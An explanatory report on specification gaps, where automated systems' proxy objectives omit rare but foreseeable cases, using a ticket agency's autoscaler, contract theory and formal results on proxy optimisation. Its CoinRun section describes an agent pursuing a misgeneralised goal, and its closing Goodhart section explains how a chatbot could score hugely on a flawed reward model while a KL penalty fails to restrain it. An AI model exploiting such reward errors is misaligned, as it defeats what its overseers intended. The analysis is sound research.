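# Rare but Foreseeable Cases Missing from the Objectives of Automated Systems

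## What a specification gap is

A specification gap is a situation or quantity that matters to the people responsible for an automated system but is missing from the objective they gave it. The idea applies to any machine that acts without supervision, from programs that add and remove servers in a data centre to self-driving vehicles. Such a machine works towards a measurable target, and on most days nobody notices the difference between that target and what its owners want. This report covers gaps that become apparent on rare but foreseeable days, such as a leap day or the day of a city-wide power cut.

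Suppose a ticket agency runs its website on twenty servers and uses a small program to adjust that number. Every five minutes the program checks the average processor load, adding two servers if it is above 70 per cent and removing two if it is below 30 per cent. The rule saves money at night and handles busy afternoons, and nobody reconsiders it for eleven months. Then tickets for a summer festival go on sale at ten in the morning, and at five past ten the database behind the website locks up under the rush. The servers' processors are almost idle while they wait for the database to respond, so the average load drops to 8 per cent. At ten past ten the program removes two servers, and it removes two more every five minutes after that. When an engineer frees the database just after a quarter to eleven, only four servers are left to serve the whole queue of buyers.

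The agency wants every buyer to get a prompt answer on every day of the year, and it wants to spend no more than that requires. This is the intended objective, which is what the people responsible for a system want from it in every situation. The program has a simpler aim, to keep the average load between 30 and 70 per cent. This is the proxy objective, the measurable stand-in for the intended one. The specification gap is that the proxy does not include whether buyers get answers. The sale morning with its locked database is an omitted case, a particular situation that falls in the gap. One gap can contain many omitted cases. For example, a broken cable between the servers and the database would have produced the same 8 per cent.

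A little notation makes the trouble exact. Write m(s) for what the program measures in situation s, and a(s) for the action its owners would want there. The program chooses its action from m(s) alone. If two situations s₁ and s₂ give the same measurement, m(s₁) = m(s₂), but call for different actions, a(s₁) ≠ a(s₂), then no rule that rests on this measurement can be right in both, however carefully someone tunes the thresholds. A quiet night and a locked database both read 8 per cent. On the quiet night the agency wants fewer servers, and on the sale morning it wants to keep them all. (Other gaps have a different structure, since a program can also measure the right thing and give it no weight.)

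*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) draws the same distinction for machine learning in different terms. It separates the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the proxy the designer writes down), and the revealed specification (what the system does). Its example is a robot that must move a mug without breaking anything. Although the agency's program doesn't learn, the three levels fit it well enough, and for eleven months its revealed specification looked the same as the ideal one.

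### Self-managing systems and where the objective enters

The agency's program is a small self-managing system, one that monitors itself and changes its own configuration, resources or actions without waiting for a person. IBM turned such systems into a research programme in 2001 and called it autonomic computing, after the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious effort. Paul Horn, the company's director of research, presented the idea in a speech on 8 March 2001, according to Ganek and Corbi's *The dawning of the autonomic computing era*. In IBM's manifesto, *Autonomic Computing*, published that October, Horn argued that complexity had become the main obstacle to progress in the industry. He wrote that some operating environments already had more than 30 million lines of code and that the world would soon run short of people able to look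 after them. Ganek and Corbi added that operator error caused about 40 per cent of system outages, which was another reason to take people out of routine operation.

The structure that engineers associate with the programme comes from *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003). It pairs each managed element, such as a server, a database or an entire application, with an autonomic manager that runs a four-step loop around a common store of knowledge. The manager monitors by gathering readings through sensors, analyses whether they call for a change, plans a set of actions, and executes them through effectors, the controls by which it can alter the managed element. Like a thermostat, which IBM's glossary gives as the simple example of feedback control, the loop acts when the current state differs from the desired state.

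On the morning of the sale, all four steps of the agency's program worked: it monitored by averaging the load over its servers, analysed by comparing 8 with 30, planned by picking two servers, and executed by shutting them down.

People have to supply the desired state, because nothing in the loop does. Kephart (2005), in *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing*, describes a manager that monitors "the variables of interest", checks how far they stay within agreed bounds, and calls a planner if they do not. People have to choose those variables and agree those bounds beforehand. Walsh, Tesauro and colleagues, in *Utility Functions in Autonomic Systems*, distinguish three forms of such guidance. An action rule states exactly what to do in a given situation, as the agency's rule does. A goal states a result, such as every page within two seconds, and leaves the actions to the system. A utility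 function assigns a number to every state, so the system can look for the best state rather than just an acceptable one.

A utility function sounds as if it ought to leave nothing out, but it can score only the attributes that go into it, and each of these has to come from a sensor or from a calculation on sensor readings. In the prototype data centre that Walsh and colleagues built at IBM, every application i has a function Uᵢ(Sᵢ, Dᵢ), where Sᵢ lists levels of service such as response time and Dᵢ is the demand from users. The system as a whole tries to make the sum of these functions as large as possible. Moving a server from one application to another takes time, so each application's manager must put a value on servers before the demand for them arrives. For every possible amount of resources R it computes

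Û(R) = max over C of U(S(C, R, D′), D′)

where C stands for the settings the manager can adjust, D′ is the demand it forecasts, and S(C, R, D′) is a model that predicts the service users would get. A central arbiter then divides the servers so that the total of the Û values is as high as it can be.

This calculation can miss a case at several points. S may lack a quantity that the owners care about. The model may hold for ordinary states but fail for an unfamiliar one, for instance because it assumes that more servers always mean faster service. D′ comes from past demand, which Walsh and colleagues would supplement with "special knowledge of the typical usage patterns". A festival sale is not typical, so it enters the forecast only if somebody knows about it and adds it. Such systems can include rules for unusual conditions. Horn's manifesto, for example, has pricing rules that respond to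 a heatwave and a contract that changes suppliers during peak hours.

A better proxy may also just replace one gap with another. Nextgov's *IBM's autonomic goals* (2004) describes an IBM product that monitored transaction time and allocated more servers when performance degraded. With this measurement, the agency's program would have kept its servers on the sale morning and added more, because transaction times soar when a database locks. But sending queries from more servers would not unlock the database.

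Kephart and Chess, who worked inside the programme, saw the danger early. They wrote that autonomic systems would greatly reduce human errors but also "greatly magnify the consequences of any error humans do make in specifying goals". They thought such errors would be hard to trace because a policy affects a system's behaviour only indirectly. They concluded that engineers had to get the goals right in the first place and also make systems behave reasonably when the goals are wrong. Two years later, Kephart still considered it a serious challenge to specify when a system should act by itself and when it should alert a person. These were experienced designers' judgements about systems that mostly did not exist yet, and they had no failure data to support them.

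### Rare but predictable

Horn hoped that autonomic systems would stay reliable under "a wide range of anticipated circumstances", and perhaps one day through unpredictable events as well. Some conditions fit neither category because the designers did not have them in mind, even though anyone could have predicted them from information they could look up.

A rare but predictable condition is one that a system seldom meets in operation but whose date, or at least whose type, was known beforehand. Leap days are an example. The calendar has 97 of them in 400 years, or about one day in 1,506, and their dates are known centuries ahead, yet the leap day of 2012 brought down much of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The first working day of the year is another example. On that day in 2021, the messaging service Slack had an outage in which servers disappeared much as the ticket agency's did.

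Cities have lost power before and will again, but nobody can predict when. A leap day has a known date, so an engineer can test for it by setting a test machine's clock forward. A blackout, however, has to be detected from the system's own readings as it happens, and it may have disturbed those readings.

Hindsight bias can make an event seem foreseeable once it has happened, so a claim that a case was foreseeable should rest on a record from before the event, such as a calendar, a log of an earlier occurrence or a warning. For the festival sale, the agency's own sales calendar is such a record. If the database had also locked for a few minutes during the previous year's sale, that day's log would be better evidence, because it would show the fault as well as the date.

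To pass the test, the record must be specific enough that an engineer who read it would know what to try, because every event has a precedent if it is described loosely enough ("something will break one day"). The record only has to cover the condition, not everything that followed from it. For example, 29 February is foreseeable from a calendar, even though the calendar doesn't show which program will mishandle the day or how that program will affect others. Passing the test does not prove that anyone was negligent, since the record may have been in another department or among a thousand other warnings, most of which came to nothing.

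### The forms an omission takes

Two more terms belong here. A reserve is capacity held back that has value only when an unusual condition occurs. A fallback is the action a system takes when it judges that its normal rule does not apply. Omissions take these forms:

- A missing quantity: the objective gives no value to something the owners need, such as a reserve of idle servers.
- A missing situation: the rule has no entry for a condition, such as a date that exists only in leap years.
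- A signal that changes its meaning: low processor load means "no work" on a quiet night and "stuck" on the sale morning.
- A fallback that fails when many units need it at once: one driverless car can stop and call a control room, but in a blackout the whole fleet calls together.

A single incident can involve more than one of these gaps. The agency's rule misread a signal and also gave no value to the spare servers that would have cleared the queue once the database came back.

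### Failures of other kinds

In a plain coding error, the program departs from the rule its author meant to write. If someone at the agency had typed 3 per cent instead of 30, the servers would have stayed on all night, and comparing the code with the written rule would have revealed the mistake. The program in the example, however, followed its rule exactly. Leap-day faults are harder to classify. A program that finds "the same day next year" by adding one to the year works on every other day, but on 29 February it produces a date that does not exist. Many engineers would reasonably call that an ordinary bug. This report also counts it as an omitted case because the rule does not define a result for that day.

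An event is unforeseeable if nothing like it had been recorded before. If the festival database had locked because of a type of hardware defect that no one had ever reported, the agency could fairly blame bad luck for the lock, but hardly for the rush of buyers.

Some proxies fail in ordinary use. Rudner and Toner discuss platforms that recommend whatever keeps users engaged, which for some users means extremist content, and an Amazon tool that rated job applicants by their similarity to people the company had already hired. The tool gave lower ratings to CVs with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". These objectives also leave something out, but engineers were able to find the Amazon tool's fault in its ordinary output after several months, whereas the agency could have studied eleven months of ordinary output and found nothing.

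The last neighbour of the specification gap arises when a system that learns picks up a different goal from the one its designers specified. The two are easy to confuse because both stay hidden until conditions change. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained a software agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it earned its reward by reaching a coin. During training the coin always lay at the far right end of the level. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. The paper points out that this can happen even when the reward function is perfectly specified, as it was here, so rewriting the objective would not have helped. More varied training did help. The researchers trained further agents with the coin placed at random in between 2 and 11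 per cent of cases, and the more often it moved, the less often the agent ran past it. At the ticket agency there was no learned goal, and the fault lay in the rule that people had written.

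## Why foreseeable cases are left out

People who write contracts, like people who write objectives for machines, have to give instructions now for conditions that will arise later. Economists call a contract complete if it provides explicitly for every condition that could arise. *Economic Analysis of Contract Law* (Shavell, 2003) gives the example of a couple who hire a wedding photographer. A complete contract would have provisions for the photographer falling ill or getting an offer from another wedding on the same day, and for one of the couple falling ill or the engagement being broken off. Real couples sign something closer to "Photographer shall take wedding pictures on March 14".

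That one-line contract still implies an instruction for every condition, because the photographer has to turn up whatever happens. Shavell uses "gap" only for contracts that lack even an implied instruction, such as one that covers sun and rain but not cloud. A specification gap can be either kind. The ticket agency's rule resembled the one-line contract because it still produced an action on the morning of the sale, but the action was wrong. A program that looks for 29 February in a non-leap year has a gap in Shavell's narrower sense.

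Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied the theory of incomplete contracts to artificial intelligence. They compare a learning system's reward function, the formula that scores each action in each situation, to a complete contingent contract, which sets a worker's reward for every action in every state of the world. Such a contract would give the worker a reason to do exactly what the employer wants. They call errors in reward functions "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", for much the same reasons that contracts are incomplete.

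### The cost of a clause

Tirole's review *Incomplete Contracts* (1999) lists the reasons economists usually give for gaps in contracts. The parties may not foresee a contingency (a condition that may or may not arise), or they may foresee so many that describing them all would cost too much. A court must also be able to understand each term and check whether its condition occurred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find similar reasons in machine design. Designers may not think of a circumstance, may decide not to spend effort on it, or may not know how to put it into a reward. In a self-managing system, sensors replace the court in checking conditions, so a clause about locked databases would have been useless to the agency without a new measurement.

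A leap day is fairly easy to handle, since a line of code can describe it and the computer's clock can detect it. The main difficulty is finding every place in a large program where the date matters. A city-wide power cut is much harder to plan for than a leap day, though it is just as easy to name.

Dye (1985), in *Costly Contract Contingencies*, put such costs into a formal model by charging a fixed amount for each contingency. Shavell (2006), in *On the Writing and the Interpretation of Contracts*, whose first example of an omission happens to be a leap year that the parties overlook, charges a fixed amount per term and works through a small case. A seller can make a product from one of four materials. Conditions are normal with probability 0.8 and difficult with probability 0.2. In normal conditions material D is best and gives the parties a joint payoff of 22. In difficult conditions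 material C is best and gives 12, while D gives only 8. Each term costs 2 to write, so the two obvious contracts compare like this:

- Use D in normal conditions and C in difficult ones: 0.8 × 22 + 0.2 × 12 − 4 = 16
- Use D always: 0.8 × 22 + 0.2 × 8 − 2 = 17.2

The parties know that difficult conditions may arise and what they would want then, but they still do better by not writing a term for them. A second term would improve the outcome by 4 one time in five, an expected gain of 0.8, but it would cost 2. If each term cost only 0.2, they would write both and end up with 19.6, compared with 19 from writing only one. In general, a specific term is worth writing only if the probability of its contingency times the improvement over the best alternative exceeds the term's cost.

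Tirole reports that economists often criticise the fixed cost per contingency as ad hoc. Under that assumption, a clause that keeps a wage constant in real terms would cost an infinite amount to write, since it provides for infinitely many price levels, yet anybody can write it in a line. Similarly, a program can use the single rule "Never remove servers while requests are waiting" to cover the locked database, the broken cable and some faults that nobody has listed. The hard part is noticing that the program should measure waiting requests. Tirole also wanted case studies to establish how much writing costs matter in practice, so the explanation based on those costs is a plausible argument about incentives but not yet a measured regularity.

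### Cases that people foresee but cannot describe

Tirole separates contingencies that people cannot foresee from those they can foresee but cannot describe. He argues that for rational parties the first kind does not exist. For example, a research unit and its customer cannot describe an invention in their contract, because the research is meant to discover it. But they can foresee that an invention may be worth a certain sum to the customer. They can therefore fix a price now and agree that, once the researchers describe the invention, the customer will either buy it at that price or decline it and pay nothing.

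In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) showed that the cost of describing or foreseeing conditions need not prevent the parties from reaching the best contract, provided they can forecast their possible payoffs and attach probabilities to them. The result depends on further assumptions, which must be stronger if the parties can renegotiate. Hart and Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model meant to give incompleteness a rigorous basis. Tirole thought the result might be more of a challenge to modellers than a description of real contracts.

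The second step of the research contract, in which people describe what they could not have described before, is the useful part for a designer. An engineer may expect that every year or two some reading will cause the program to make a mistake that costs tens of thousands, without knowing which reading it will be. She can cover such cases by having the program stop and call a person to decide what to do. This works only if the program can detect that something is unusual, which the agency's program could not do.

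### What fills the gaps between people

Contracts between people work better than their wording suggests, because somebody interprets them. Shavell imagines a man who orders an oak floor for his kitchen without conditions. In about 3 per cent of cases he would not want oak. If a shortage delayed delivery by six months, for instance, he might prefer maple. A court could infer this from the order and allow the substitution. People who expect sensible interpretation can write shorter contracts.

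Shavell proves that when interpretation costs nothing, the best method of interpretation is always better than literal enforcement. For any contract term that courts enforce literally, they could fill the gap in contracts that omit it with whatever the term required. Parties who had written the term could then delete it, get the same result and save the cost of writing it. Everyone else could keep writing the same contracts as before.

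Ordinary software follows its instructions literally. If oak is unavailable for six months, a purchasing program instructed to buy oak will wait six months. Shavell notes that parties write more detailed contracts when courts refuse to interpret them. By the same reasoning, a designer should write more clauses for a machine than an employer would for a person. Designers who are used to delegating to people will tend to write too few.

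Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a human worker with a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. After the robot goes into service, a vase appears in its path. The robot earns a reward for boxes and loses nothing for breakages, so it knocks the vase over. A woman hired on the same terms would walk round it, although her contract doesn't mention vases either. She knows that her employer might charge her for the damage or dismiss her, that other people might think less of her, and that she would feel ashamed. She might still reasonably let the vase fall if the boxes held equipment that trauma patients urgently needed, because these considerations don't amount to a fixed rule about vases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for machines will also have to draw on norms from outside the reward function, but they offer no experiment to support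 this.

People do not always fill gaps well. Scott points out in *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts* that courts often lack the information to judge what the parties did. Sometimes a court sees the gap and declines to fill it. In 1992 the United States Congress passed a law that put royalties on digital recorders. Congress had drafted it in great detail, but for a type of tape recorder that never became popular, and its definition of digital recordings excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. *The governance misspecification problem* recounts that when the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early mp3 player, the court applied the wording even though it acknowledged that its reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act."

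### The designer's choice

Shavell's rule needs one change for a machine, which meets the same conditions again and again for years. Let c be the full cost of a clause, including the work of thinking of the case, writing the clause and testing it. Let n be the number of times the designer expects the condition to arise during the system's life, and L the loss that the clause would prevent each time, net of anything the clause costs to run. The clause is worth writing if

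c < n × L

If a condition arises at random with probability p each day and the system will run for T days, the expected number of days on which it arises is n = p × T.

It is reasonable to leave a case out if it is so rare or harmless that the effort of including it outweighs the expected harm of omitting it, or if a person will be available to handle it easily. Simplicity is also valuable in itself. *The governance misspecification problem* cites the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's comparison of "Speed Limit 55" with "drive safely". The speed limit forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but drivers and police can apply it far more easily.

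Leaving a case out is a mistake if the expected loss from omitting it is larger than the cost of adding a clause to cover it, and the designer could have known this. The expected loss has to include losses to everybody whose interests the owners are supposed to protect, even if the team that writes the program never pays for them. The rule assumes, as Shavell's model does, that the parties are risk-neutral, so a certain loss of 50 counts the same as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 50,000. If losing 50,000 would bankrupt a firm, it should pay more for the clause than the rule suggests.

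Suppose a system holds 10 units of computing capacity in reserve and could rent them out for 1 per unit per day. Each day has a 1/1000 chance of a surge in demand, and a surge without the reserve costs 50,000. Renting out the reserve earns 10 a day but loses an expected 50,000/1000 = 50 a day, for an average net loss of 40 a day, or 40 × 1,825 = 73,000 over five years. A clause that protects the reserve for that period is therefore worth writing if it costs less than 73,000. Renting out the reserve would be better only if surges came less often than once in 5,000 days.

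Suppose a policy earns 10 a day in rent but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of a surge that loses 50,000. The proxy objective counts the rent but not the surges, and the designer tests the policy for a year. The chance of no surge in that time is 0.999^365, or about 69 per cent, and the designer would then record a gain of 3,650. About one trial in four would have exactly one surge and a loss of 46,350. More than two in three designers would therefore accurately report a gain, although the policy's expected result for the year is a loss of 14,600.

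The designer would need a trial of about 2,995 days, more than eight years, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one surge. Showing that surges are rare enough to justify releasing the reserve takes even longer. At the same level of confidence, a year without a surge rules out only surges more frequent than about one in 122 days, and ruling out anything more frequent than one in 5,000 days would take 41 years without a surge. Running the trial at ten sites for a year cuts the chance of missing every surge to 2.6 per cent, but only if surges occur independently at each site. If one event hits all ten sites on the same day, the extra sites add almost no information.

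Adding more runs within the same period does not test a system on conditions that occur only on dates outside it. A trial from March to November cannot include New Year, whether it runs at one site or a thousand. Even a trial from 1 March 2012 to 28 February 2016, which is 1,460 days, would not have included a leap day.

When a condition is tied to a date, the designer can get n from a calendar instead of estimating it. A system with a five-year life will meet five New Years and almost certainly a leap day. The surge in the example is more frequent on average than leap days, which normally come 1,461 days apart, but there is a 16 per cent chance that five years will pass without a surge. Setting a test machine's clock forward may be enough to test for a leap day, but to test for the first working day of the year, the engineer also has to simulate the users who all return to work that morning.

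### Cost or carelessness

Designers may also leave out foreseeable cases because they don't take enough care. Rasmusen (2001) gives this suspicion some support, finding that the standard explanations for incomplete contracts don't account for many contracts "which ought to be complete but are not". The missing contingencies are often disasters, accidents or changes in market prices, which a court can easily verify. When people reuse a contract, the effort of writing these contingencies down is also spread over many uses. This applies even more to software, because a clause written once can run in every copy of the program.

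Defenders of the cost explanation can answer that thinking also takes effort, since a designer must think of a case and estimate p and L before applying the rule to it. Shavell's model assumes that the parties can work out the best contract for free, and he admits in a footnote that this fits poorly with his assumption that writing it is costly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield include saving mental effort among the reasons for incomplete rewards. But a designer cannot work out whether a particular case is worth thinking about without first thinking about it. The defence could also excuse any omission, because one can always assume that the thought would have taken too much effort.

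Even if complete objectives are impossible, that does not excuse leaving out 29 February, which anyone can list. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that they are impossible for language models because real applications are too complex for anyone to list every possibility and human values are hard to translate into a reward function. Both points seem right, and they imply that something will always be missing.

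It is fairer to judge the designers by the information they had. If the team that released the reserve had a log of three surges in the past eight years, someone had already done the work of discovering the case, and only drafting and testing remained. Leaving it out was then a mistake, however good the trial looked. Without a log, a careful designer could run the one-year trial, read its results correctly and still release the reserve, because a year without a surge is the most likely result.

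## What optimisation does to whatever the objective omits

A quantity that an objective omits may stay at its old level for years if nothing else can use the resources that maintain it. Otherwise, a system that keeps raising its score will eventually take those resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled this idea mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) and proved two theorems about it.

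In the model, a person wants several things from the world and has to act through a machine, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a robot. The model has these parts:

- L attributes, s₁ to s_L, are numbers that describe everything the person cares about. Higher is better for each of them.
- The true utility U(s), which corresponds to the intended objective, rises with every attribute.
- A resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so more of one thing eventually means less of another.
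- Each attribute i has a lower bound, bᵢ.
- The proxy Ũ depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and it rises with each of those J.

The robot changes the state step by step, within the constraint, and the proxy either rises as high as it can go or grows without limit. The model places no restrictions on the route, so the theorems cover any optimisation method that reaches either outcome.

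Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, which represents the limits of users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated this, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell. The same happened with every other pair of attributes in the proxy.

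Anyone can check the numbers by hand by setting every lower bound at 0. Suppose that revenue and engagement both have the value a, that diversity and well-being both have the value c, and that the site uses its whole budget, so that a² + c² = 50. As the robot raises the proxy, the site moves down this table:

| a | c | Proxy (2a) | Omitted attributes (2c) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 14 | 16 |
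| 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

Giving each of the four attributes an equal share of 5 produces a total of 20, the highest the budget allows. Until that point, optimising the incomplete proxy raises the total because it moves resources to attributes that had too little. After that, it lowers the total, and the last step has the worst trade-off, with the proxy gaining about 0.14 while the omitted attributes lose 2. Leaving out fewer attributes improves the final state but does not make it ideal. A proxy that includes three of the four attributes ends with 5.77 for each of those three, or 17.3 in total, while a proxy that includes only one ends with a total of 10.

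### The two theorems

According to Theorem 1, if the process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound in that state. To prove this, suppose that some omitted attribute were still above its bound. The robot could lower it slightly, which would free some of the budget without changing the proxy. It could then use the freed budget on an attribute that the proxy includes, and the proxy would rise. The supposed final state therefore did not have the highest proxy score, so the process could not have settled there.

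Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and add that the final state may not be bad. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which it must be. For every utility level u, however low, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least u must be compact, ignoring the lower bounds. Loosely, this means that moving far enough in any direction eventually breaks the constraint or brings utility below u. If this condition holds, then for every incomplete proxy and every u, full optimisation ends below u, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, there is at least one incomplete proxy for which this need not happen.

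The main half of the proof uses the same trade as before. Because the collection is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can raise the score by lowering an omitted attribute further and using the resources this frees. A robot that maximises the proxy therefore exceeds the highest score in the collection, and every possible state that scores higher is worth less than u.

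Compactness tends to hold when each attribute has diminishing returns on the resources it uses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure these returns by an attribute's sensitivity, the gain in utility divided by the extra resources used. On the website, sensitivity is 1/(2s) for an attribute of size s, so in the third row of the table, a small part of the budget would add seven times as much utility if spent on diversity as it does when spent on revenue.

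The proviso about how far an attribute can fall is easy to overlook. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), a supplement containing the proofs from an earlier version, called compactness "the key criterion", and the later text lists a low enough bound as a second criterion. For the website with bounds of 0, the damage stops at 14.1, although the theorem is often summarised as guaranteeing unlimited loss.

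### Reserves and rare days

Neither theorem is about rare events, and the model has no element of chance, so applying it to rare conditions means extending the theorems. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth describes one way to do this, by letting each attribute stand for an expected value instead of a known one.

On that reading, a reserve of idle servers is an attribute. Its expected value is positive, but on an ordinary day it is hard to tell from waste, so a proxy built from ordinary days gives it no weight. The reserve also draws on the same budget as the attributes the proxy does count. By the argument of Theorem 1, a program that keeps optimising such a proxy ends with the smallest reserve it is allowed to hold.

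The reserve can shrink without anyone deciding that it is unnecessary. The program releases one server at a time, and an engineer who reviews any single release sees a saving and no loss of service. The recommendation site's staff might notice their content becoming monotonous as it happened, but a shrinking reserve gives no such sign because service suffers only later, when the missing servers are needed.

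Some omissions don't fit this pattern. Mishandling 29 February brings a program no benefit, and optimisation neither causes the fault nor makes it worse. The ticket agency's rule doesn't fit either, because it keeps processor load within a band rather than maximising a score. If the agency had told its program to minimise spending on servers while keeping ordinary afternoons running smoothly, the model would describe it well, and the program would cut the spare servers first.

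### The dispute over compactness

Neth accepts Theorem 1 but argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition for harm. To show that it is too weak, he gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, neither attribute can fall below 0, and the resource constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each. Optimising a proxy that counts only happiness leads to about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. This lowers true utility from 6 to 4.25 if the world starts with 3 of each, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if the world starts with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't determine whether optimising the incomplete proxy does harm.

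The second complaint is that compactness excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. Most organisations have such a limit, since a firm cannot lose more than it owns. If the threshold for an acceptable state is below that limit, every state is acceptable, so the set of acceptable states has no bound as attributes fall. Yet one can rescale an unlimited utility function to lie between 0 and 1 without changing how it ranks states, so the proxy still leads to the same bad state even though compactness no longer holds.

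Neth proposes two replacements:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound.
- Actual Balance: at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound now, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its bound is worse than the present one.

Given Theorem 1, Minimal Balance implies that full optimisation does not reach the best state, and Actual Balance implies that it ends in a worse state than it started in. Both conditions use the lower bounds as given, and neither requires unlimited utility.

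Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. The first row of the website's table, worth 16, does not meet this condition, because a site with no diversity could still be worth 17.3 if it shared its budget among the other three attributes. Optimising revenue and engagement still lowers the site's value to 14.1. With only one omitted attribute, this complication disappears and the condition becomes practical to check. Actual Balance holds for the reserve in the earlier example, because renting it out lost more than it earned.

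This account seems better for self-managing systems. A reserve cannot fall below zero units, so a theorem that needs very low bounds hardly applies to it. With Neth's version, an engineer can try to work out whether the system would be worse off than today if it had none of a given feature, whatever it gained elsewhere. Neth also defines the ideal proxy loss as the gap between the best achievable utility and the utility the proxy delivers, which is 20 − 14.1 = 5.9 for the website. Measuring and maximising the true utility is worthwhile if doing so reduces utility by no more than that gap.

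Both papers describe where optimisation ends but not how quickly it gets there. A program might take an hour to use up a reserve, or it might take longer than anyone will run it.

### When a gap stays harmless

Weak optimisation may never reach the harmful range. Between the first and second rows of the table, optimising the incomplete proxy raises true utility from 16 to 20, so a site that stopped there would be better off. Neth considers a policy of stopping as soon as things get worse, but points out that people would need to know whether true utility is rising or falling, and that the effects may come late. The effects of cutting a reserve nearly always come late, so a team that waits for a visible decline will stop only after the surge.

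Theorem 1 also depends on competition for resources, because its proof assumes that the robot gains something by lowering the omitted attribute. A correct rule for leap days uses next to no resources while the system runs, so an optimiser would gain almost nothing by removing it. Nor can it gain by removing something outside the system's control, such as a backup generator that the program cannot switch off or sell.

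A proxy may protect an omitted quantity by accident if the two are correlated. A program scored on response times during busy afternoons will keep some spare servers, because responses slow down without them. But the score protects only as many servers as the busiest ordinary afternoon requires, because any more would not improve it. The correlation can also break once a system optimises the proxy. Neth shows that Theorem 1 applies even to a proxy that measures something people do not value at all and use only because it usually goes along with what they do value. If the two compete for resources, the valued attribute still ends at its minimum.

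### Rare, large errors in a proxy

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the law's force depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, which is how quickly the probability of a discrepancy falls as its size grows. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which too much optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal.

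Suppose an engineer can choose among a great many configurations, and that their true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A proxy scores each one with some error. In one version the errors also follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. In the other, 999 configurations in 1,000 have no error, and the remaining one has a score that is 10 too high. The rare error has only a tenth of the variance of the ordinary one. The engineer keeps the configurations that score above a threshold, and their average true value is:

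| Threshold | Ordinary errors | Rare, large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 4.1 | 0.06 |

The proxy with rare errors is slightly better than the other at the lower threshold but almost useless at the higher one. Hardly any configuration is good enough to reach 8 without the error, so nearly all of those that reach it do so because of the error, and their true value is about that of a random pick. An engineer who tested the proxy only at low thresholds would have no warning of this.

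*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved the general result. The proxy score is U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve. (The error of 10 in the table is bounded, so it is heavy-tailed only loosely.) If X and V are independent and X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, then as the threshold rises, the average true utility of the options scoring above it returns to the average for all options. If instead the tail of X is light enough and V has no upper limit, that average grows without limit, so some quite imperfect proxies remain useful however strongly they are optimised.

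Developers commonly train a chatbot to score well on a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. As a safeguard, they add a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's behaviour has moved from what it was before. Kwa and colleagues showed that when scores are heavy-tailed, a chatbot can have an enormous average score and almost no penalty. Suppose a chatbot behaves as before on 9,999 occasions in 10,000 and does something that scores a million on the remaining one. Its average score rises by about 100. If the scores are heavy-tailed, with the original chatbot's chance of exceeding a score t falling as 1/t², the divergence is only about 0.002. If that chance falls exponentially, as e⁻ᵗ, the divergence is about 100, and the penalty discourages the change. This type of safeguard can therefore keep a system's behaviour normal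 almost all the time and still fail to restrain it in rare cases.

Tests of two openly available reward models were more reassuring. The researchers used the models to score 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings written by a chatbot, and also searched for strings with exceptionally high scores. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, although one test was ambiguous and the search could not cover every possible string. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

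Independence is the less plausible assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think it fails in practice. In their example, errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true utility, but occur only among mediocre options, so strong selection picks mediocre options. They suspect that a dependence between error and utility explains why hard optimisation of small reward models reduced true quality in earlier experiments. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and grade how strong the effect is.

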